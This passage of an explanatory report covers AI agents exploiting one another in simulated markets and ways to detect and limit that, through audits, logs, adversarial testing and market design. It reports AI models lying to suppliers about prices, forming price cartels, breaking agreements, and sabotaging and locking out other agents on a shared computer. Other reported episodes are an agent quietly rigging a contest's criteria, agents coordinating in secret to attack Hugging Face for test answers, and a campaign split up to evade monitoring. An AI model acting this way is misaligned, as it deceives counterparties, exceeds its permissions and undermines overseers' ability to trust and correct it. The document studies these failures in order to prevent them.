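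This evidence is weaker than the price data. A sample of 28 people could easily miss a moderate preference, and complaints in opposite directions might cancel out on the fairness scale. But the survey showed participants their results from all four runs, which made comparing them easier than it would be in ordinary life. Someone who sold a bike for $38 would never see the $65 that another agent would have got, so they would have no reason to switch.

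Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who did so paid no less. Anthropic notes that other research has found larger effects from instructions, and that its own market was a friendly one among colleagues.

### Is a better bargainer exploiting a weaker one?

Opus gained at Haiku's expense, but exploitation also requires a systematic error, and the prices alone don't show that there was one.

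A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked the price down. If Haiku regularly asks for too little, that is a systematic error, and buyers who profit from it are exploiting it even if they treat Haiku like any other seller. But if Opus does better because it writes more attractive listings or handles several buyers well, Haiku may just be less good at selling, without having any particular bad habit.

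Researchers could test whether Haiku's opening prices are its weakness by giving it the opening prices that Opus chose and running the market again. If most of the gap disappeared, the opening prices would be the weakness. If the gap stayed the same, they could test another possible weakness, such as how quickly Haiku makes concessions.

If the explanation is a general gap in skill, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the better model. If it is a specific habit, even a strong model can lose money, as when a small model learned to lie to GPT-OSS-120B about rock-paper-scissors, and the losses can grow as more agents learn to exploit the habit. No agent in Project Deal trained against the others, so the experiment provides little evidence about the danger of agents learning to exploit such habits.

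### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market where agents for customers looked for businesses such as a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, and agents for businesses sent them proposals. All the models tested had a strong tendency to accept the first proposal they received. The researchers found that this weakness made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as making a better offer.

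Suppose two contractors offer to do the same job, one for $500 and one for $450, and the $500 contractor's agent replies a second earlier. A customer's agent that accepts the first proposal overpays by $50. If the $500 contractor's agent learns from its results, it might try $520, then $540, and find that customers' agents still accept.

Accepting the first offer can be reasonable, since waiting has drawbacks and a better offer may never come. It is a mistake when other proposals are about to arrive and the agent could easily compare them. The experiment measured the agents' habit of accepting the first offer, but not how much businesses would gain by learning to exploit it. The researchers also note that small changes to a market's rules can greatly affect the outcome. If the market held all proposals for a minute and then delivered them in random order, being a second faster would no longer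 help.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has given many models a simulated vending machine, $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the instructions told the model to "do whatever it takes". Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel with its rivals and raised a price by 75% when one of them ran short of stock.

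Later Claude models behaved similarly, with exceptions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists lying, illegal cartels, threats against rivals and refusing refunds. Only some of this is exploitation. A cartel is collusion, and raising a price when a rival is out of stock is opportunism, though it becomes exploitation if the rival keeps running out because it plans badly.

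The clearest exploitation was of suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request for a discount. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. If the second supplier had known the truth, it could have won the order at just under $1.35, so believing the lie cost it up to 35 cents a can. In another run, Opus 5.5 took about 21% off the prices it had really paid and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

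Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows it made up the number. Both examples come from runs in which the model had no competitors. The suppliers were simulated, and a real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice.

Agents also exploited each other's trust. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a vending-machine simulation, each paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus complained to Sol and matched its price, and Sol reported Opus to the simulation's "management", which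 never intervened.

Sol gained because the others kept their agreements, but only until Opus responded. Opus was no more reliable than Sol in general. Vending Times reports that Opus broke 11 agreements in these games, while Sol broke two and Kimi one.

### What Anthropic said caused it

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, this training unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so the company removed it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by the new model and less price-fixing than before.

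Opus 4.8, the new model, was also much easier to exploit. Anthropic reports that it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. In the single-player version, with both models at their highest effort level, Opus 4.7 ended the year with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. In one run, Opus 4.8 lost over $9,000 to an upsell. Advantage Alignment had a similar drawback. It made agents harder to exploit but also taught them to take some advantage of generous partners.

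Anthropic's explanation fits the difference between these two models, but they differed in other ways too, and the misconduct did not disappear for good:

| Claude model | Price-fixing with rivals | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Less than before | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Invented a competing quote |
| Opus 5 | In all six Arena games | Broke 11 agreements |
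| Opus 5.5 | Never | Invented supplier prices |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could control the rival's supplies. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote to other agents far more often, so it had more opportunities to collude.

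Models can do well without lying. GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting its suppliers' real prices, though it joined price cartels. Later, GPT-6 Sol became the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it won three of its four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, but it kept lying to suppliers. Honesty towards suppliers and willingness to fix prices seem to be partly separate habits.

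Nobody at Anthropic was trying to produce a model that cheated suppliers, so the exploitation was unintentional in the sense used here. However, the instruction to do whatever it takes made the exploitation more likely, and in some cases the agents' reasoning shows them working out the lie. The agents mostly used general bargaining tricks, and the evidence doesn't show any of them studying one opponent over time and finding an error specific to that opponent.

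### When models read announcements differently

Sol's price agreement worked against Opus for one day. In an experiment from *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model kept losing throughout a ten-round game.

The researchers had a group of five agents play six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, saw all the announcements, and then chose its action. The announcements weren't binding. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other. They saw their own ratings again before the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

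The biggest differences appeared in the diner's dilemma, in which five agents order either a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. The scores given in the paper imply these payoffs:

| Agents ordering the expensive dish | Score for each cheap order | Score for each expensive order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | – | 2.0 |

All five agents do better if they all order the cheap dish than if they all order the expensive one. But whatever the others order, an agent gains 3.8 by switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one, because the other four pay most of the extra cost.

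When one Llama agent played with four GPT agents and made its announcement first, it averaged 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. From the payoffs above, one can work out how often Llama must have ordered the cheap dish if the others always ordered the expensive one:

| Other four agents | Llama announces | Llama's average score | Rounds in which Llama ordered the cheap dish |
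|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | First | 0.82 | 31% |
| GPT | Last | 0.23 | 47% |
| Claude | First | 0.02 | 52% |
| Claude | Last | −0.10 | 55% |

For the two rows where Llama announced first, these percentages also predict the other agents' scores to within about 0.01, so the others must have ordered the expensive dish nearly every time. If Llama had done the same, all five agents would have scored 2.0. Each time Llama ordered the cheap dish, it lowered its own score by 3.8 and raised each of the others' by 1.2.

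The gap lasted from the first round through the tenth, although Llama had access to the results. Shi and colleagues think the models treated announcements differently. Llama acted as though the others would do what they announced, so when they announced cheap orders, it ordered the cheap dish too. GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. This would explain why Llama did worse when it announced last, since it had received more announcements by then and relied on them.

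But Llama may also just tend to order the cheap dish. Llama agents in groups of five almost always announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99, close to the best score they could all get. Trust in other agents' announcements can't explain those cheap orders, because the others had almost always announced expensive ones. Running the mixed groups without announcements would help to separate the two explanations.

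Llama had a systematic habit that lost it points and benefited the others. The expensive dish was the best choice for GPT and Claude whatever Llama did, so they didn't have to discover the habit to benefit from it. When GPT and Claude agents played together, they scored exactly 2.0 each. In the first round, about 90% of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth they announced the expensive dish and ordered it.

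The private plans give some evidence about the agents' aims. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, the private plan showed that more than 90% of the broken announcements were lies from the start, though Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect what produced the model's choice. The losses depended heavily on the game. The gaps were at most 0.45 in a game about contributing to a shared fund, and below 0.40 in three others, where trusting an announcement does less to transfer points to whoever made it.

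### Three agents, one program, three languages

Agents can harm each other without trading anything. In experiments from August 2026, which also included the pricing game where agents colluded, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a shared computer. Each copy had four hours to rewrite a Python program on that computer in a different language, and at first the copies didn't know about each other. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model and had seen similar behaviour in real use.

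All the models quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others' by shutting down each other's programs, locking each other out and disguising their own software as something harmless. Some agents gave up. In other runs, one agent won by locking the others out.

Some agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their sabotage, apologised to each other in notes, agreed on a truce and asked for a person to decide. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended this way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after the four hours. When runs with Opus 4.8 or a Mythos model settled, most did so in less than two hours.

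More capable models weren't better in every respect. Mythos agents often locked other agents out before negotiating with them. On a real company's system, a lockout of even a few minutes could do damage.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and accepted the result, which meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

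Most of this was conflict rather than exploitation. The agents wrongly assumed that the others were hostile, but none of them gained from that error, and all three usually lost time. The rigged contest was closer to exploitation, because the Rust agent benefited from the others' willingness to accept its criteria. It would count as exploitation only if they regularly accept such criteria too easily, which Anthropic did not test.

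Anderson describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of answers to their own cybersecurity tests. This was a different problem because the agents were cooperating against an outsider, not exploiting each other.

### A queue that almost nobody got through

In another of the August experiments, agents had to submit their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

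It makes sense for one agent to send requests more often if the others don't, but when every agent does it, the queue fills up and hardly any requests get through. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first version of the code the same name.

None of the agents gained from the flooded queue, so this was a failure to coordinate. But their predictability could also make them exploitable. An outsider that knew every copy would send its requests 30 times a second might sell them priority places in the queue at a high price, though the experiment included no such outsider.

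### Trusting a source that lies

Anthropic also tested whether a model could work out that one of its sources was lying. The model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four simulated scouts. Each scout saw part of the situation, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable.

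The overlap made it possible to catch the liar. If one scout reports that traffic on a road is moving at 60 kilometres an hour and two others report 20, the first is probably wrong. If this keeps happening, the model should start ignoring that scout. Anthropic compared each model with two simple policies, one that trusted every report and one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

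As the scripted liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in the route task fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. The liar gained nothing by lying, so the test measured a weakness, not exploitation. An agent with something to sell could profit from the same weakness, as Opus 5.5 did when the supplier believed the price it had invented.

Making models more suspicious of everyone wouldn't solve this. In a related test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts all four agents knew favored the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Sometimes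 the agent with the crucial fact didn't mention it or didn't insist on it, and sometimes the others went with the apparent consensus. An agent that dismisses any report contradicting the majority would be harder to fool with a single lie, but it would also ignore a correct report from a lone dissenter.

### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Software agents were changing each other's work on a shared system long before language models could. Wikipedia's volunteers run bots that fix links, remove vandalism and do other routine jobs. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often these bots reverted (undid) each other's edits over ten years. On the English-language Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times in that period, while the average human editor reverted other people about three times. The researchers described this as fighting that could go on for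 years.

Geiger and Halfaker repeated and extended the analysis later that year and looked at what the bots were doing. They found that the great majority of these reverts were routine maintenance, and often a form of cooperation.

Maintenance of redirects can look like a conflict between bots. Suppose "NYC" sends readers to a page called "New York City", and an editor renames that page "New York (city)". One bot updates the redirect to match. A year later, another editor changes the name back, and a second bot updates the redirect again. This restores the version from before the first bot's edit, so a program that compares versions counts the second bot's edit as a revert of the first. Both bots did what their owners wanted, and readers reached the right page each time.

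Some bots did get into real conflicts, but counting reverts couldn't distinguish those conflicts from other reverts. To tell them apart, Geiger and Halfaker used the notes that bots leave with each edit, the time between edits, and the rules that Wikipedia's editors had agreed on. If two bots change the same line back and forth every few minutes, they probably have incompatible instructions, but if two edits are a year apart, the later one is probably a response to something that changed in between.

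On the computer that the three Claude agents shared, counting stopped programs and removed accounts would also be misleading on its own, because administrators regularly do both as ordinary maintenance. Disguise is better evidence of conflict, since a bot that fixes redirects has no reason to hide what it did. But the Opus 4.6 agents that disguised their work and the Mythos 5 agents that openly held a contest had the same problem. The program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three users would not get what they asked for.

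## How can it be detected?

Geiger and Halfaker could separate real bot conflicts from maintenance because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit. Few markets keep a record like this. When two companies' agents trade, each company usually has only its own agent's messages and results. For example, the buyer's log may record a price of $103 but not the $100 the seller charged everyone else.

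The losing side may also have no reason to look for exploitation. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs.

Monitoring each agent separately can miss the problem too. Anderson argues that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. In a 2025 case, hackers had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and passed them to other copies of Claude, and Anthropic's monitoring failed. That attack was deliberate, but monitoring agents separately can miss similar problems in markets. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that bidding agents can jointly reduce what a seller receives while each agent's bids look exactly like a competitive bidder's.

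### Training an adversary before release

A developer can freeze a copy of an agent and train an adversary against it, as researchers did with KataGo. Timbers and colleagues checked how well this works in games where they could calculate the exact answer. In one of them, a small version of poker, they first trained an agent for 100,000 games with a standard method. Different opponents won these amounts from it:

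| Opponent | Average winnings per game |
|---|---|
| A nearly optimal program | 0.72 |
| An adversary trained against the agent | 2.23 |
| An exact best response | 2.39 |

The nearly optimal program plays safely and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so its winnings reflect less than a third of the weakness. By the exact measure, the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random.

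The adversary's winnings are only a lower bound on what an agent could lose, and the true figure is sometimes much higher. Against a bot that always calls in a much larger poker game, the trained adversary won only 69% of what a perfect opponent could win. A simpler method with a hand-written poker rule won 99%, because the rule happened to assume that the opponent would call. Against a bot that played at random, the trained adversary won 99% and the simpler method 65%. Because one adversary's failure to find a weakness is weak evidence of safety, developers should try several kinds and report the largest loss that any of them caused.

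Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training the adversary needed. By that measure, KataGo's weakness was far harder to find than GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to accept a false claim about scissors.

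In trading and bargaining, both sides of a deal can gain, so the developer has to measure how much worse the tested agent does than it would against ordinary opponents, as well as how much the adversary earns. The adversary may also profit from a flaw in the simulated market. The agent might then lose less in a real market than in the test, so the test result is no longer a lower bound.

### Cross-play and simulated markets

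In a cross-play test, agents from different makers interact without special training. The test costs less than training an adversary and is closer to what happens after release, but it reveals only weaknesses that existing agents exploit.

Testing an agent against copies of itself can be misleading. In the diner's dilemma experiment, Llama agents did very well among themselves but badly against Claude agents.

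Vending-Bench Arena is a cross-play test when the competing models come from different companies. In a game between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Andon Labs found that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. To learn whether such behaviour depends on the opponent, testers would have to try many pairings. Ten models make 45 pairs. If each pair plays 50 games, then swaps roles, such as buyer and seller, and plays 50 more, the total is 4,500 games. An eleventh model would add 1,000 more.

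Simulated markets make errors easier to measure because the testers know facts that real traders keep private, such as the true prices that Opus 5.5 lied about. But agents may behave differently in a simulation than in a real market.

Developers publish few tests of this kind. In August 2026, Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards (the reports they publish with new models), apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's card for that model lists "multi-agent orchestration", or how well agents work together, among the capabilities tested. Developers may have added other evaluations since then. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, discusses one section under the heading "The Anti-Swarm".

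Vending-Bench Arena doesn't measure exploitability either, because nobody trains an adversary against the models. A developer might hesitate to publish a measurement of exploitability in case it helps others exploit the model. The developer could publish how much the model lost and how much training the adversary needed, without describing the exploit.

### Auditing a pricing bot's own log

After release, an operator can check how much better its bot could have done. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a way to do this from the bot's own log, without data from competitors. The method is designed to detect collusion. A seller passes if its prices were close to the best response to the market, because a colluding seller skips profitable price cuts. A bot that another agent is exploiting also responds poorly to its market, so the same calculation could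 reveal it, though Hartline and colleagues didn't test this use.

For every round, the log must contain the price, the sales, and the probability with which the bot chose each possible price. Suppose a bot with no costs charges $10 in 80% of rounds and $12 in the other 20%, chosen at random:

| Price | Rounds | Sales | Revenue per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 800 | 400 | $5.00 |
| $12 | 200 | 90 | $5.40 |

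The bot chose the rounds at random, so the 200 rounds at $12 are a fair sample of the whole period. Charging $12 instead of $10 in the other 800 rounds would have earned about 40 cents more per round, or $320 in total. The average regret over all 1,000 rounds is therefore about 32 cents per round. If the bot's probability of choosing each price changes over time, the auditor weights each sale by 1 divided by the probability of its price in that round.

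Swap regret measures how much better a bot would have done if it had replaced every use of one price with another. Ordinary regret would miss exploited bots such as a buyer that accepted free items and then overpaid. If a bot's swap regret is close to zero, it has lost little to exploitation.

High regret is harder to interpret, because the bot may just be learning slowly, without anyone gaining from its mistakes. An outside auditor also may not know the seller's costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that sellers with high prices can pass an audit by appearing to have high costs. Conversely, a bot that a rival has exploited by pushing it to charge too little may look like a seller with low costs. The bot's owner can avoid this problem because they know the real costs.

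The original audit works only if the bot tries every price at least occasionally. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the bot never tried. Each result from either version applies to only one run of the bot, so the operator has to repeat the audit after an update or when the market changes.

The amount of data could be a bigger obstacle. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a number of rounds that is enough to pass bots with an acceptable level of regret and fail those with more than twice as much. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number is:

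(number of prices × highest price / (lowest probability of any price × acceptable regret))²

With ten prices up to $10, a lowest probability of 5% and an acceptable regret of 50 cents a round, the formula requires 16 million rounds. That number is enough even in difficult cases, and a real audit may need far fewer. But halving the acceptable regret quadruples the number of rounds, so the method suits online advertising auctions better than a shop that changes its prices once a day.

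Regulators could inspect the bot's code instead, but Hartline and colleagues object that this takes expensive expert work, can expose trade secrets, and reveals little about a neural network. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, study an option in between, in which an auditor queries a frozen copy of a pricing policy and maps how it responds to different prices. In simulated Q-learning bots, some features of these maps correlated strongly with collusive profits. An auditor with this access could also train an adversary against the copy.

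### Market surveillance and replays

An exchange sees every participant's orders, so it can examine both sides of a trade. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail covers all stock and options exchanges. It links each order's receipt, routing, changes, cancellation and execution, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). An older system that regulators still use contains only completed trades, so it would show almost nothing of fake orders like Sarao's. The newer trail wouldn't have captured his orders either, because it covers stocks and options and the E-mini is a futures contract.

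With such records, investigators can calculate who gained from whom. If one trader keeps profiting from another's orders, investigators can check what the profiting trader was responding to.

Very fast exploitation is harder to trace across firms. A November 2026 proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The winning margins in London's latency races were thousands of times smaller, so investigators would need the exchange's own message log to determine whose message arrived first.

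Investigators can replay the market with one agent swapped for another to estimate what would have happened, which the record alone doesn't show. They first rerun it with the original agent to check that the replay matches the record, then make the swap and compare the results. Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so they need to run each version many times.

The main difficulty with replaying records is that the recorded counterparties can't react to new choices. Suppose a seller raised its price to $103 because the buyer had accepted $102 the day before. If the replay substitutes a tougher buyer that refuses $102, the seller still asks for $103. Replaying records therefore works best for decisions that barely affect the other side, such as which of three existing offers to accept. For a longer negotiation, investigators have to run the counterparties' agents too. Anthropic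 could do this in Project Deal because it ran all the agents, but in an ordinary market the other companies would have to provide copies of theirs.

### Investigating a 3% premium

In an invented example, a manufacturer's buying agent deals with 21 sellers on one platform and buys from each 40 times in three months. Each order is worth about $1,000. The agent pays 20 of the sellers the market average and Seller K 3% more. The premium costs the manufacturer about $1,200 over the three months.

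Chance is the easiest explanation to check. If individual prices typically differ from the market average by 6%, an average over 40 purchases typically differs by 6% / √40 = 0.95%. The probability that at least one of the 21 sellers would show a 3% premium by chance is less than 2%. With only ten purchases from each seller, that probability would be about 70%.

The other explanations require more information:

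| Check | Result that suggests an ordinary premium | Result that suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare orders for the same part, quantity and delivery time | The premium disappears | The premium remains |
| Find out what other buyers pay K for the same thing | They also pay 3% more | They pay the average |
| Give half the orders, at random, to a different buying agent | It pays K the same premium | It pays less |
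| Hide the manufacturer's stock level from K for half the orders, at random | The premium stays the same | The premium shrinks |

If the premium disappears when the manufacturer compares similar orders, K was probably selling products that are harder to make or delivering them faster. Some kinds of better service, such as reliability, don't appear on an invoice. Suppose K delivers late 1% of the time and the other sellers 6%, and a late delivery costs the manufacturer $600. K's reliability is then worth 5% × $600 = $30 an order, the same as the premium.

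Comparing a buyer's prices with what other buyers pay K can mislead if they all use the same model, because K may be overcharging all of them. The comparison should therefore include buyers with different models. If most buyers on the platform overpay every seller in the same way, the market average is also too high, and the buyer may be overpaying the other twenty sellers despite the original 0% figure.

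Suppose the premium remains for identical orders, other buyers pay K the average, and hiding the stock level cuts the premium from 3% to 0.5%. Most of the premium would then come from the buying agent revealing that it is running out of parts, and K would be exploiting that habit. But with 20 orders in each half, a difference of this size could easily be luck. The manufacturer would need about 150 orders, or around 11 months of buying, to be fairly confident. Even then, it couldn't tell from the prices whether anyone at K intended this.

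### Logs, identifiers and incident reports

The manufacturer can't see what other buyers pay K, but the platform can. A useful platform log would include rejected offers, messages and timestamps as well as completed sales. Someone also has to read the log and act on it. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the warning emails.

Whether anyone can keep a complete log depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. An organisation can log everything its own agents do, and a shared platform can make logging a condition of joining. On the open internet, there may be no one with a record of both sides of an interaction. The report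 lists standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

The US audit trail gives each customer a code that lets regulators follow that customer's trades across brokers without storing a name. An identifier for AI agents could work the same way, but it should also record the version, because an update can add or remove a weakness. Without identifiers, investigators have to guess, as researchers did when they used similarities in code to link seven Ethereum bots to a single operator. The platform should hide the version from other traders, because an agent that knows which model it faces can reuse what it has learned about that model's weaknesses.

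Incident reports can reveal small losses that nobody would investigate individually. A $1,200 premium may not be worth a manufacturer's time, but 30 similar reports about K would be. If the reports instead involve many sellers and one buying agent, the weakness is probably in that agent. Incident reports will always undercount exploitation because many of those who lose money never notice.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year. The approved budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, partly because trading grew more than expected, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that brokers and asset managers have long complained about their share of the cost. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system from 29 exchanges and associations and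 asking Congress to fund it, which would move the cost to taxpayers. SIFMA, a securities industry group, had called for this in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

Privacy has been just as contentious. Plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit accused the SEC of enabling "dystopian surveillance" of investors. The audit trail no longer has to collect customers' names and addresses, so regulators must request them separately from brokers. Logs from language-model agents could be more sensitive, because the agents' messages may include a person's budget or reasons for selling.

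A regret audit can also expose trade secrets, since a bot's price probabilities reveal a lot about its strategy. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest estimating these probabilities from the prices the bot actually charged over short periods, which works if the bot learns slowly. An independent tester could also examine a frozen copy of the bot and publish only the result.

It would make sense for developers to pay for exploitability tests, because one test covers every copy of a model. Operators could pay for regret audits of their own bots. Platforms already handle both sides' messages, so they could store them most cheaply and recover the cost through fees. But a platform that earns a commission on each sale earns slightly more when a buyer overpays, so it may be reluctant to search the stored messages for exploitation unless a regulator or its customers can demand it.

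## Which design measures leave less to exploit?

If a manufacturer finds that its buying agent reveals when parts are running low, it can retrain the agent, or the platform could collect sealed bids from all 21 sellers for each order. Seller K would then risk losing the order by adding 3%, even if it knew the manufacturer was short of parts. Sealed bids would protect every buyer on the platform, including those whose weaknesses nobody has found, whereas retraining removes only one habit from one agent.

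### Changing the agents or changing the game

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) makes the general case for changing the agents' environment. To make a large population of agents safe by training, developers must know or control what goals each agent will have, and even then the group may behave in ways that no single agent learned. Graber instead treats the agents' characteristics as partly unknown and looks for rules under which agents don't benefit from causing bad outcomes.

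A mean field game is a mathematical model of very many similar agents, each of which responds to what the whole population does instead of to particular opponents. Graber applies it to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board and 684 of them joined the attack. They could already produce the answers to their tests, but many believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Most of those who joined at the peak wanted information about the scorer or access to it. In a simplified form of the model, an agent attacks only if:

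belief × reachability > (1 − belief) × hazard

Belief is the probability the agent gives to the scorer checking. Reachability is how quickly an attack could alter the evidence, and hazard is the rate at which the agent expects attackers to be caught and shut down. Rearranging gives the belief above which attacking pays, hazard / (hazard + reachability). With some illustrative numbers:

| Design | Hazard | Reachability | Attacking pays if belief is above |
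|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Evidence harder to reach | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Detection more likely | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Evidence out of reach | 0.5 | 0 | Never pays |

Telling the agents that nobody checks would also prevent the attack, but then the test couldn't catch cheating. Graber prefers to keep the evidence out of the agents' reach, for example with logs they can't alter, because this works whatever the agents' goals are. Decoy records that raise an alarm when an agent touches them would increase the hazard.

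The model has had limited success in explaining the incident. In the version that best reproduces how many agents joined and when, the agents don't interact. They hold different beliefs and react to the same public discoveries. A few coordinating agents made those discoveries, and the model takes their timing as given. Nobody has tried Graber's remedies on a similar population, and the agents in the incident attacked an outsider rather than each other. For reducing exploitation, the useful part is the method of finding the condition that makes a harmful policy profitable and removing it. Graber also cites a proof that rules alone always leave some possible gains unrealised, so better agents would still be worth having.

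### Trading halts and price bands

Stock markets have changed their environment in this way for decades. A price band blocks trades too far from a reference price, and a trading halt temporarily stops all trading. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the US market-wide halt came into use in 1988 and stopped trading only once before 2020, then four times in ten days as the pandemic began.

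Trading halts and price bands limit how far a feedback loop can run and give people time to find a fault. In the 2010 flash crash, E-mini futures began to recover soon after a five-second trading pause, though one case can't establish that the pause caused the recovery.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders rush to sell before a halt. An investor who expects the market to close may sell now to avoid being stuck with shares while bad news arrives. This pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derived the effect from a model and checked the model's predictions against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased.

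China introduced a market-wide trading halt with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. Halts and price bands can also worsen each other's effects. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index was within about 3% of triggering a halt. The evidence on price bands alone is mixed, according to *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018).

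A known threshold for halting trading may create something new to exploit. If trading halts when the market is down 7%, an agent could learn to sell at 6%, wait for frightened investors to push the loss to 7%, and buy back at a lower price when trading resumes.

Defenders of halts can reply that these problems come from how the halts are designed. Chen told Vereckey that the threshold should be wider where prices normally move more, and that regulators should look for signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs of such a breakdown in March 2020, so those four halts may have been unnecessary. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, which reduces the magnet effect in its model.

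### Order limits and kill switches

A trading firm can also limit its own software. An order limit rejects orders that are too large, come too often or would take the firm's holdings past a set amount. A kill switch cancels all open orders and blocks new ones.

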